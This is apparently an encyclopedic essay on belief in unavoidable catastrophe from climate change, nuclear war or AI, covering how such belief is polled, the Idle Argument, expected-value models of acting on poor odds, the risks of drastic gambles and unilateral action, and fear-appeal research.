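# Belief in unavoidable catastrophe and the willingness to act: resignation, radical politics and support for AI safety

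## What does it mean to believe catastrophe is inevitable, and who believes it?

Belief in unavoidable catastrophe is the conviction that a disaster such as nuclear war, catastrophic climate change or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will come whatever anyone does. Climate writers call the public form of this belief doomism, and many of them fear that it makes people give up. It might instead turn people against the institutions that let the danger grow, or leave them working as hard as before. Some people who talk of doom mean an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), while others mean something much smaller, and this difference causes a good deal of confusion.

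Religious versions of the belief are old and still common. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 US respondents expect the world to end in their lifetime. The modern secular version took shape around nuclear weapons. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the US atomic bomb project had founded, printed a "Doomsday Clock" on its cover, with midnight standing for the destruction of civilisation. In 2007 its editors also cited climate change when they moved the hands. The image suits nuclear war, which is a single event, better than it suits climate change. Warming comes by degrees, so it may be too late to meet one target but not the next. Fears about AI again centre on a single decisive event. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for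 AI Safety, a US non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in the AI debate also believe in technological inevitability, the idea that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone else decides. This differs from believing in doom, since one can hold it and expect the result to be very good.

People who argue about AI risk often state their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is the probability they give to advanced AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This usefully distinguishes "likely" from "certain", but it doesn't show whether they think effort matters. Write $p_0$ for the probability of catastrophe if people make no serious effort to prevent it, and $p_1$ for the probability if they do. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% might believe that $p_0$ is 80%, that $p_1$ is 20%, and that there is a one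 in three chance of a serious effort. Someone else might put both $p_0$ and $p_1$ at 60%. Only the first person has a reason to act, though both would give a pollster the same answer.

### Four beliefs behind one word

Thinking catastrophe is likely just means having a high p(doom). An inevitability belief is the special case in which $p_0$ and $p_1$ are both 100%, or so close that the gap doesn't matter. Conditional inevitability is the belief that catastrophe is certain under the current political or economic order but less likely under another. Some people also think that some harm can no longer be prevented, but that the amount still depends on what people do.

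On climate, that last belief is close to what the science supports. Johnstone and Stickles (2024), in *Navigating the climate change minefield*, note the UN climate panel's 2023 warning that some impacts are probably already irreversible, but they also cite research disputing that it is too late to avoid catastrophic change. *I have no future* (2025), a comment article in a sociology journal, likewise argues that limiting warming would still save a great deal. A belief of this kind is much harder to hold about extinction, which does not come in degrees.

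Pollsters have worded their questions about this very differently. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports an online survey of 1,126 US adult citizens in December 2025. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) covers 23,704 adults under 75 in 31 countries, 1,001 of them American, in January and February 2026. Two older US surveys also have useful wordings. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2018) covers 1,278 adults in March 2018, and CBS News' *Most Americans say climate change should be addressed now* covers 2,143 residents in September 2019. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll of 3,524 adults in March 2026.

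| What US respondents chose or agreed with | Share | Nearest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction (YouGov) | 25% | Catastrophe is likely |
| Countries won't avoid the worst impacts (Insurance Journal, on Pew) | 62% | Catastrophe is likely |
| Humans could reduce warming but won't, because people are unwilling to change (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication) | 22% | Catastrophe is likely |
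| "Humans can't reduce global warming, even if it is happening" (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication) | 14% | Certain whatever anyone does |
| "Climate change is beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it" (Ipsos) | 21% | Certain whatever anyone does |
| Avoiding the worst effects is possible but needs a drastic change in the steps taken (YouGov) | 40% | Perhaps certain unless institutions change |
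| It is already too late to avoid the worst effects (YouGov) | 9% | Certain, or too late for full prevention only |
| Humans can slow climate change but not stop it (CBS News) | 48% | Too late for full prevention, harm still open |

In two polls taken three months apart, 62% of Americans expected countries to fail to avoid the worst effects of climate change, but only 9% thought that failure was already settled. Quoting the 62% as evidence of doomism confuses expecting failure with believing it is inevitable.

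These questions measure belief in conditional inevitability less well than the other beliefs. A "drastic change" in the steps taken could mean a carbon tax passed by an ordinary parliament or a revolution, and the 40% presumably includes people with each in mind. Respondents were not asked whether present institutions could prevent catastrophe. This makes it harder to learn whether expecting catastrophe makes people radical, because conditional inevitability is the belief most likely to do so.

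The Ipsos item has a different fault. It combines two claims, "beyond our control" and "too late", and someone who thinks the climate changes by itself can agree with the first without expecting a catastrophe.

Commentators also confuse the belief with what people do about it, and several terms from psychology help to distinguish the two. Fatalism is the belief that one's actions make no difference to the outcome. Its opposite is efficacy, which psychologists divide into confidence that an action works (response efficacy), that "I" can carry it out (self-efficacy), and that "we" can succeed together (collective efficacy). A person can reasonably think that their own flights and heating make no measurable difference to the climate but that a country's laws do. Resignation is a behaviour, in which people withdraw effort, attention or political support because they think the outcome is fixed.

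Fatalism and disengagement are easily confused, as a Swiss example shows. In Swissinfo's *Climate fatalism and disengagement in Switzerland are on the rise* (2026), Ipsos analyst Marcus Burke took the 29% of Swiss respondents who said it was too late as a sign of "climate fatalism" and linked it to public disengagement. But he also pointed out that the Swiss were more likely than their neighbours to believe their government has a clear plan (32%, against 19% in Germany). People who leave a problem to a government they trust may be disengaged without being resigned. The Swiss sample was also only 500 people, so the three-point lead over France on the "too late" item could easily be noise.

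When people do act, social psychologists call the action normative if it stays within a society's accepted rules (voting, lawful marches, petitions) and non-normative if it breaks them (sabotage, violence). Radical groups may improve or worsen the public's view of moderate groups in the same movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect.

### How many people think it is too late

*Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, through an online panel in May and June 2021. Respondents did not know the topic before they began, which reduces the chance that mostly worried people took part. The researchers asked them whether climate change made them think any of seven things, including "Humanity is doomed". Of the respondents, 55.7% said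 yes to that statement, 40.7% said no, and the rest preferred not to say. The share who said yes was highest in India (74.0%) and the Philippines (73.3%) and lowest in Nigeria (42.2%). It was 51.0% in the United Kingdom and 45.7% in the United States.

This result doesn't show that half of all young people believe catastrophe is inevitable. The question has no time frame and doesn't define "doomed", and respondents could not say "probably" or "unless". Hickman and colleagues concede that yes/no scales can inflate agreement, although they argue that a "prefer not to say" option reduces the problem. Their tables suggest that the problem remained. In India, 74.0% said that humanity is doomed and 43.7% said that governments are doing enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. These shares total well over 100%, so at least one Indian respondent in six must have said yes to both. Those respondents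 can't have been expressing a settled conviction that disaster is coming regardless. The survey also weights each country equally whatever its population, so the 55.7% describes the ten samples combined, not the world's youth.

Agreement is much lower when the question is more precise, though these figures come from adults of all ages. Across 31 countries, Ipsos found that 25% agreed that climate change is beyond control and that it is too late to do anything about it, while 48% disagreed. Agreement was 17% in Great Britain and Canada and 62% in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed. A similar share, 52%, disagreed that there is no point in changing our behaviour because it won't make any difference, a statement closer to fatalism than to doomism.

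American figures vary a good deal with the format of the question. PBS NOVA's *A Record Number of Americans Understand That Global Warming Is Happening* describes a Yale and George Mason University survey of 1,114 adults in which 86% did not think it too late to do something. The undated *Report on Climate and the American mind*, apparently a summary of a different wave of the same series, gives a lower figure, with 60% disagreeing that it is already too late. A change in the answer options could produce this gap without any loss of hope, and in the Ipsos poll nearly a third of Americans neither agreed nor disagreed.

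### Are there more doomists than sceptics?

Johnstone and Stickles, linguists at the University of British Columbia, begin their paper with a much stronger claim about the United States. They write that doomism is now more prevalent there than climate scepticism and is the main reason people cite for opposing climate action. They rely on two surveys, both in the table above.

The comparison of numbers comes from a 2018 Yale survey that asked respondents which of five statements came closest to their view. The statement "Humans can't reduce global warming, even if it is happening" was picked by 14%, and the statement that it isn't happening by 9%. These figures support the claim, but when the same respondents were asked directly whether global warming is happening, 14% said no, which makes the two groups equal in size. On a further question, 28% attributed warming mostly to natural changes,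 which most people would also call scepticism. Some of the 14% whom Johnstone and Stickles count as doomists are probably sceptics, since the words "even if it is happening" make the statement easy for a doubter to choose.

In a CBS News poll, scepticism was a more common reason than fatalism for opposing climate action. The pollsters asked for reasons only from the roughly one third of Americans who saw no need to address climate change soon. The top reason was that people exaggerate the problem (39%), followed by "there's really nothing we can do about it" (26%, or about 9% of all adults). Fatalism looks more common than denial in other figures that seem to come from the same poll. The National Catholic Reporter says 23% believed that humans can do nothing at all about climate change, while only 9% told CBS that it isn't happening. But CBS also found that people who see little human contribution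 to climate change are less likely to think humanity can do anything about it, so the 23% includes sceptics.

Part of the trouble is deciding who counts as a doomist. Johnstone and Stickles define doomism as the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable. In their experiment, however, they counted respondents as doomist if they combined a high sense of urgency with a low sense of feasibility or of personal agency. That includes people who think humanity could solve the problem but probably won't. By this looser measure the claim might be right, since the "can't" and "won't" answers in the Yale survey total 36%. But it would then be a claim about pessimism, and pessimists who think the problem can be solved have good reason to support climate policy.

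Newer polls don't support the stricter version. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, reports that in April 2026, 16% of 1,068 US adults thought that global warming isn't happening and 27% thought it mostly natural. The two recent figures for "too late" are 9% from YouGov and 21% from Ipsos. Comparing across pollsters is crude, but both figures are below 27%, and only the Ipsos figure, which comes from the double-barrelled question, is above 16%.

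### Extinction by AI

There is less evidence about AI, and most of it measures how worried people are or how likely they think catastrophe is. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. People can be concerned about something they think has only a 2% chance of happening, so this is weak evidence of how many expect extinction, and even weaker evidence of how many think it is unavoidable.

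*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance. These are frightening estimates for a profession to make about its own work, but they are far below 100%. Both surveys date from 2023, and opinion may well have shifted since, as AI systems have become far more capable. Even if a newer poll found higher probabilities, it would not show whether respondents think anything could lower them.

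## When does near-certain catastrophe justify giving up or gambling?

People who expect a catastrophe often conclude straight away that there is no point in trying to stop it. Greek philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument (or Lazy Argument) and used it to attack the Stoics, who taught that fate determines everything. Lexitechnia's *The Lazy Argument* translates Cicero's version, in which a sick man wonders whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't either way. One of these must be his fate, so there is no point in calling.

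Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that fate often ties an outcome to the action that produces it. Cicero gives the example of Laius, the father of Oedipus, who can't be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. So the mistake in the Idle Argument is the words "whether or not". The patient may be certain to recover only because he is certain to call the doctor, and without a doctor he might have had a 20% chance.

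Likewise, someone can be sure that a catastrophe is coming because they are sure that governments won't act. Some Americans told Yale's pollsters that humans could reduce global warming but won't, and they seem to believe roughly this. That belief still gives people a reason to act, because it implies that catastrophe is much more likely without a serious effort ($p_0$) than with one ($p_1$).

Chrysippus's reply doesn't apply to a person who really thinks that both probabilities are 100%. He accepted that some outcomes don't depend on what anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this example inapt, because the day of Socrates' death depends on what he does. A safer example would be that Socrates will die at some point. A high p(doom) therefore doesn't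 justify giving up without evidence that the catastrophe is unavoidable, like mortality, rather than possibly avoidable, like an illness that a doctor might cure.

Historians still disagree about how much the reply achieves. Chrysippus's own writings on fate are lost, and the sources that Ferreira (2012) discusses are Cicero, the Christian writer Origen, and Diogenianus, a critic of the Stoics quoted by a later author. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that Alexander, a later follower of Aristotle, misunderstood the Stoics on many points, but defends one of his versions of the argument as a sound objection to them. One lasting worry is that if calling the doctor is also fated, the patient may wonder why he should bother to decide. Probably the best Stoic answer, given in course notes from the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, is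 that "fated" only means brought about by ordinary causes. The patient's thinking is one of those causes, so he can't skip it and expect the same result.

### Working for an outcome that is certain

Many Marxists had the opposite problem, because they thought socialism was inevitable but still asked workers to take great risks for it. In November 1850, after the revolutions of 1848 had failed, Marx wrote that a new revolution was as certain as the next economic crisis, in a passage quoted by the British socialist John Molyneux. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, devoted a chapter called "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency" to why anyone would struggle for something that is bound to happen.

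Cohen's basic answer is close to Chrysippus's. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes a footnote from an earlier book, in which he argues that if the revolution is inevitable, it is because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of it. Similarly, a much stronger army may be certain to win a war, but only because its soldiers will fight.

This explains why the soldiers as a group have to fight, but each of them still has a reason to stay at home, because one more makes no difference if enough others are sure to turn up. In the Gifford lecture *Hegel in Marx*, Cohen discusses a second answer that suits the individual better. Marx gave socialists the task of "shortening and lessening the birth pangs" of the new society. Its arrival may be certain, but the date and the number of people who die on the way are not, and one person's work can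 affect both.

Cohen did not think that this rescued the doctrine. He argued that treating politics as midwifery was a mistake and had done great damage, because people who are sure that the answer will emerge from history tend to neglect hard choices about strategy and the design of the society they want. His complaint also applies to conditional inevitability. Someone who thinks that present institutions make catastrophe certain can easily assume that removing them will remove the danger. That needs separate evidence, since a revolutionary government would inherit the same power stations, warheads and data centres, and might manage them worse.

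Cohen's socialist hopes for the inevitable outcome and wants people to keep doing what they are bound to do, whereas someone who fears advanced AI wants them to stop. Suppose that each AI company builds dangerous systems because it expects its rivals to build them anyway. The catastrophe is then "inevitable" only as long as the companies hold those expectations. One engineer who resigns may change nothing, but an agreement the companies could verify might change a great deal. Belief in technological inevitability can therefore help to produce the predicted outcome, which is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting it.

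Some people have reasons to act that don't depend on success. Vrousalis, in *Lamentation in the face of historical necessity*, discusses Thomas Müntzer, a radical preacher who set up a democratic council in the German town of Mühlhausen during the peasant revolts of 1524–25 and was executed for treason. On Marx's theory, exploitation could not end in the sixteenth century whatever Müntzer did. Philosophers generally accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so Müntzer had no duty to abolish exploitation. But he could resist it, and Vrousalis argues that Müntzer could still have had reason to do so. Vrousalis calls such acts cases of "empty hands" and considers them praiseworthy but not obligatory.

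This is a plausible defence of people who make sacrifices to carry on with hopeless work, but a much weaker defence of imposing those sacrifices on others. In the dialogue that Vrousalis imagines for him, Müntzer expects most of his followers to die as well, and whether leading them was admirable depends a good deal on whether they had knowingly accepted this. Also, if the whole point of an act is to express defiance, there is no reason to prefer an effective form of defiance to a useless one, so this defence can't help a campaigner or a researcher choose what to work on.

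### What effort is worth when the odds are poor

For people who do care about results, the usual approach is to compare expected values. Let $s$ be the probability of survival and $V$ the value of surviving. The worth of an act is the change it makes in $s$, multiplied by $V$:

$$\text{worth} = \Delta s \times V$$

The level of $s$ does not appear in this formula. Two people who put the chance of survival at 10% and 90% have equally good reason to act if each can raise it by one percentage point. Whether they should act also depends on what else they could do with the time or money, so leaving a cause can be sensible even when work on it still has some effect.

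The level of $s$ matters indirectly, because a probability already close to 0% or 100% is usually hard to move. A common model is an S-shaped logistic curve, on which effort has the most effect in the middle and little at either end. The curve becomes a straight line if one measures survival in log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does in his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of survival by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, wherever they start. It would raise a 50% chance of survival (odds of 1 to 1) to 52.5% (1.105 to 1), but a 1% chance (1 to 99) to only 1.104%.

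| Chance of survival before | Chance after adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1105% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.104% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

On this model, the project is worth about 24 times as much at even odds as at 1%. This is a reason to give up on a cause that looks nearly lost, if another has odds closer to even. Some experiments on fatalism in epidemics suggest that people relax their precautions for a similar reason. The curve is nearly symmetrical, so an optimist who puts survival at 99% has about as much reason to relax as a pessimist who puts it at 1%.

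Even a much lower return can be large. With eight billion people alive, a gain of 0.104 percentage points equals about 8.3 million expected lives. If the project takes a thousand people ten years, that comes to about 8,300 lives each, which few other careers could match. This estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured whether a thousand people can add 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe. But unless the effect is very small, the project is worth trying even if the pessimist is right that we are almost certainly doomed.

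The logistic curve is also only an assumption. If luck instead follows a bell curve, and the project is just as useful at even odds, it adds about 0.18 points at 1% instead of 0.10. A newcomer could also be more useful if other people's pessimism has led them to leave easy work undone. But to gain 2.5 points from a starting chance of 1%, the newcomer would have to move the log-odds about thirteen times as far as the same gain requires at 50%.

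Doubt about one's own pessimism matters more. If someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, the expected gain from the project is 0.34 points. That is more than three times the gain for someone who is sure of the 1%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the chance of survival is 50%. A pessimist with even modest doubts should therefore give a lot of weight to work that would help if they are wrong.

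### Too late for what?

The calculation so far treats survival as all or nothing, which is reasonable for extinction but misleading for climate change, where damage increases gradually. In many cases, effort even does more good as the outlook gets worse. If damage grows with the square of the temperature increase, avoiding the last tenth of a degree prevents about twice as much damage at 3°C of warming as at 1.5°C ($3^2-2.9^2=0.59$, compared with $1.5^2-1.4^2=0.29$). On this assumption, a person who becomes convinced that the world will miss its targets should value further emissions cuts more.

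If an ice sheet has passed a tipping point that makes its collapse unavoidable, it is too late to save that ice sheet, and trying to do so is wasted effort. It may still be possible to slow the collapse, which would give people on the coast longer to move. Climate doomism often depends on assuming that what is true of one such system is true of the climate as a whole.

Even when extinction can't be prevented, it may be possible to delay it, and each year of delay gives another year of life to everyone who would otherwise have died. This resembles Marx's birth pangs, where the end is fixed but the timing and the suffering are not. The comparison is limited, because delay doesn't make up for the loss of the future generations who would have existed if humanity had survived. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive will think a thirty-year delay achieves much of what prevention would,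 while someone who cares mostly about the very long-term future will think it achieves almost nothing.

### Does a high risk make prevention more valuable?

People who work to reduce existential risk often argue that the risk is high and that reducing it is therefore enormously important. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the "therefore". His simplest model has a constant risk $r$ of extinction in every century and a constant value $v$ for every century that humanity gets through. If humanity survives the present century, it gains $v$ for this century, and then the value of each later century multiplied by the chance of getting through it:

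$$v + (1-r)v + (1-r)^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

Now suppose that people remove a fraction $f$ of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century goes up by $fr$, so the benefit is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The $r$ cancels, so halving this century's risk is worth $0.5v$ whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this one is worth $5v$, and halving the risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving. If the risk is 1%, surviving is worth $100v$, but halving the risk adds only half a percentage point. A higher risk makes the work more effective this century, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of value.

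On the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad writes that pessimism at best has no bearing on whether reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and that under many assumptions it weakens the case. For example, if people can remove one percentage point of risk, rather than a fixed fraction of it, the benefit is $v$ when the risk is 1% and only $0.05v$ when it is 20%. If they can add 0.1 to the log-odds of surviving the century, the benefit is $0.094v$ at a risk of 1%, $0.05v$ at 50% and about $0.001v$ at 99%.

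The headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), which announced the published version of the paper, is misleading. The model doesn't include psychology, and in it hopeful people are no better at reducing risk than gloomy ones. The safety of later centuries is what matters, because it determines how much future there is to save.

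The result also doesn't favour giving up. It concerns whether the benefit is astronomical, and half a century's worth of human life is still an enormous benefit by ordinary standards. The length of the future hardly matters to people who mainly want to protect those now alive.

Thorstad's critics usually reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *High Risk, Low Reward*, the published version, treats this as the best way to rescue the argument but also as a questionable empirical assumption. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth $1{,}000v$, compared with $5v$ if the risk stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of the present risk is worth $20v$ instead of $0.1v$. Under these assumptions, a higher present risk does make reducing it more valuable,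 because the risk in later centuries no longer rises with it.

The dangerous period has to be short. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries before it falls, the chance of getting through the remaining nineteen is about 1.4%, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only $0.4v$. So anyone relying on the hypothesis needs a reason to expect risk to fall early and stay low. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter attributes the conclusions of Leopold Aschenbrenner's model to its assumption that research on safety technologies reduces risk exponentially and fast. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough, so humanity would need some larger change to be safe in the long run. Space settlement is one candidate. Another, for many people who worry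 about AI, is the development of safe and very capable AI systems, which they think could protect humanity against most other dangers.

It is hard to know what probability to give to any of this, but even a small one matters if the long-term stakes are big enough, as Thorstad points out. Someone who initially thinks the best long-term projects are $10^{15}$ times better than the alternatives, and then gives the time of perils one chance in 100,000, will still think those projects are $10^{10}$ times better. Thorstad therefore combines this objection with several others instead of relying on it alone.

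### The case for gambling

Being nearly certain of catastrophe can also make people more reckless. An ice hockey team that is one goal down with a minute left will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and the extra attacker might help it equalise. Political scientists describe leaders who escalate a losing war as "gambling for resurrection", and economists use the same phrase for insolvent banks that make very risky loans.

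Suppose the chance of survival is $s$ on the ordinary course and $g$ if people try something drastic, such as sabotage, emergency rule, an untested intervention in the atmosphere, or a rush to build powerful AI before someone less careful does. The gamble improves the chance of survival whenever $g$ is greater than $s$, so if $s$ is almost zero, nearly any $g$ is enough. The usual reasons for caution also seem to lose their force, because the catastrophe would destroy the laws, reputations and property that a gamble might destroy.

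Near-certain catastrophe can justify a gamble, but only when the stakes are all or nothing. A losing hockey team would not swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker if each goal it conceded brought a further penalty. Climate change carries that kind of penalty, since a failed gamble that adds half a degree of warming makes things worse however bad they already were. The case for gambling also depends on the claim that the ordinary course is nearly hopeless, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

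Suppose a group estimates a 1% chance of survival on the ordinary course and a 5% chance with a gamble that would wreck the ordinary course. If there is a 10% chance that the group is wrong and the ordinary course really offers a 60% chance of survival, its average chance rises to 6.9%, and the gamble becomes the worse choice. The same is true whenever the probability of this error is above about 7%, and few people can claim to be 93% sure of their model of an unprecedented event. Everyone who has been certain that the world would end by a particular date has been wrong, although no one would have survived to record a correct prediction.

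The group's 5% estimate for the gamble might also be too low, but there is usually less evidence about the gamble, because nobody has tried it and its supporters designed it. Doubts about the two estimates also don't cancel out. When $s$ is close to zero, it has much more room to rise than to fall, so admitting uncertainty tends to raise the estimate for the ordinary course.

The danger grows when many groups can gamble independently. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. If any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, and each judges its value with some error, the person who acts will tend to be the one who overestimates its value most. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to overestimate it enough to act when they shouldn't.

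A numerical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the true chance of survival is 30%, and a drastic act would reduce it to 10%. Twenty groups independently estimate the chance of survival without the act, and their errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group will want to act only if its estimate is below 10%. Each group has only about a 9% chance of making that mistake, but the chance that at least one of the twenty makes it is 84%. Although all of them want humanity to survive, the most pessimistic group will probably act and lower the chance of survival by twenty percentage points.

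Real groups talk to each other and read the same essays, so their errors are not independent. This lowers the chance that one of them strays far from the others but raises the chance that they are all wrong together. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to others' decisions not to act when those others have the same aims and information. A pessimist might object that the majority is complacent, and sometimes it will be. But if the majority can be persuaded, the pessimist has a reason to keep arguing, and a group that acts alone takes that option away from everyone. A similar problem arises when any one member of a group can veto an action that would help.

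Gambles can also damage the cause they are meant to serve. Suppose the chance of survival, $s$, is 5%, and an act of sabotage has a 2% chance of preventing the catastrophe. If it fails, it discredits everyone else working on the problem and reduces the chance of survival to 2%. The overall chance of survival with sabotage is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 4%, which is lower than the original 5%. A person who thinks $s$ is exactly zero will overlook this harm, because they believe there is no chance of survival left to reduce. The difference between 0% and 5% can therefore determine whether a destructive act makes sense, even though it may hardly affect how gloomy someone feels.

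Even if there is no chance of avoiding catastrophe, destruction still does harm. If the catastrophe is twenty years away, violence or the collapse of a government would spoil the years people have left. Most moral views also forbid killing or deceiving people for a tiny improvement in the odds of survival, and a calculation that counts only survival leaves this out.

Some gambles pass these tests. A terminally ill patient can reasonably try an experimental drug, because independent doctors have confirmed the diagnosis, the patient has consented, and failure does little harm to anyone else. Similarly, a government that thought catastrophe very likely could reasonably fund long-shot research or propose an ambitious treaty, since neither would undermine ordinary efforts if it failed. Sabotage and seizing power do not pass, because nobody independent has confirmed that catastrophe is very likely,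 and most of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

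## How does expecting the inevitable lead people to give up?

Few people calculate an expected value before deciding whether to act on a threat. Psychologists have mostly explained the decision with two models from research on health warnings, such as leaflets that try to frighten smokers into quitting. In both models, people who think that nothing will reduce the threat have no reason to act.

The older model is protection motivation theory, which the American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. A person who hears of a danger first judges how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out, and what they would have to sacrifice. In the 1975 version, Rogers multiplied severity, probability and response efficacy to get the person's motivation to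 protect themselves. Someone who believes the catastrophe is inevitable puts response efficacy at zero, so the product is zero, and telling them that the catastrophe will be even worse than they thought should not increase their motivation.

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain what people do with fear that doesn't lead to action. People ignore a warning if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think both are true deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, which Witte called "danger control". The others stay frightened, so they deal with the fear instead ("fear control"). They may deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or get angry with whoever is warning them.

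Witte's model explains scepticism better than it explains doomism. People who cope with hopelessness by denial will tell a pollster that the danger is exaggerated, not that humanity is doomed. Avoidance is the form of fear control that fits doomism best, because people can accept that a catastrophe is coming and still refuse to think about it.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Psychologists call messages that try to persuade people by frightening them fear appeals. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) found that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. Strong appeals changed behaviour most when they offered a convincing way to respond to the threat, and they produced the most defensive reactions when the response they offered was unconvincing. A defensive reaction can leave behaviour unchanged, as when a smoker throws away a leaflet in irritation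 but smokes no more than before. The finding about defensive reactions therefore doesn't establish that hopeless messages backfire, although campaigners often read it that way.

Tannenbaum (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, distinguished two versions of the claim. On the strong version, a fear appeal that doesn't reassure people about the response makes them behave worse than not seeing it would. On the weak version, it just helps less. In her database of 127 papers and 27,372 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This modest effect would put about 61% of the frightened group above the comparison group's average. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included this reassurance, called an efficacy statement, and 0.21 for those that didn't. Since 0.21 is clearly above zero, the results support the weak version.

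Telling people that a response won't work may have a different effect from not mentioning whether it works. If a leaflet doesn't say whether a vaccine works, readers keep their existing opinion, and most of them probably think that it does. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, therefore separated messages that say nothing about efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. In one of the experiments they cite, some women read that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, fear appeals worked better when they said that the response was effective, but saying that it was ineffective made no detectable difference.

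This is the closest that the health research comes to testing an inevitability message, but it isn't very close, because "less effective" is much milder than "useless". An experimenter can't easily tell patients that they will die whatever they do.

Single experiments sometimes seem to show a backfire, but their samples are often tiny. In a 1990 experiment by Self and Rogers, a stronger threat lowered intentions by 0.55 standard deviations among people who had read that the response was ineffective, but the comparison involved only 42 people, so the margin of error runs from about −1.2 to 0.1. In Wong and Cappella's much larger 2009 experiment on anti-smoking messages, the threat had an effect of −0.01 among 277 people in the low-efficacy condition and 0.81 among 278 people in the high-efficacy condition. Frightening people without giving them a response they believe in probably does little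 or nothing, rather than making them behave worse.

Even the successful messages may change people's intentions more than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that experiment, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

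Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. The critical review *Sixty years of fear appeal research* concludes that self-efficacy is especially important, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín found that reassurance about self-efficacy added nothing. Inevitability beliefs are about response efficacy, so they look more important if Bigsby and Albarracín are right.

A larger difficulty is that most of these experiments concern things people can do alone. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what others do, but nobody can prevent a nuclear war alone. Both models started with individual efficacy, so applying them directly to global catastrophes could lead researchers to mistake people's realism about their own influence for fatalism.

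### Helplessness without a belief

Another explanation of giving up began with experiments on dogs. In 1967 Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman gave dogs electric shocks that they couldn't escape or avoid. The dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different situation where escape was possible. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes a follow-up experiment that traced the effect to the lack of control rather than to the shocks themselves. One group of dogs could switch the shocks off, while a second group received the same shocks whatever it did, and only the second group tended to become passive.

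Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. This idea is very close to fatalism, which gives people who write about climate despair an obvious reason to borrow it.

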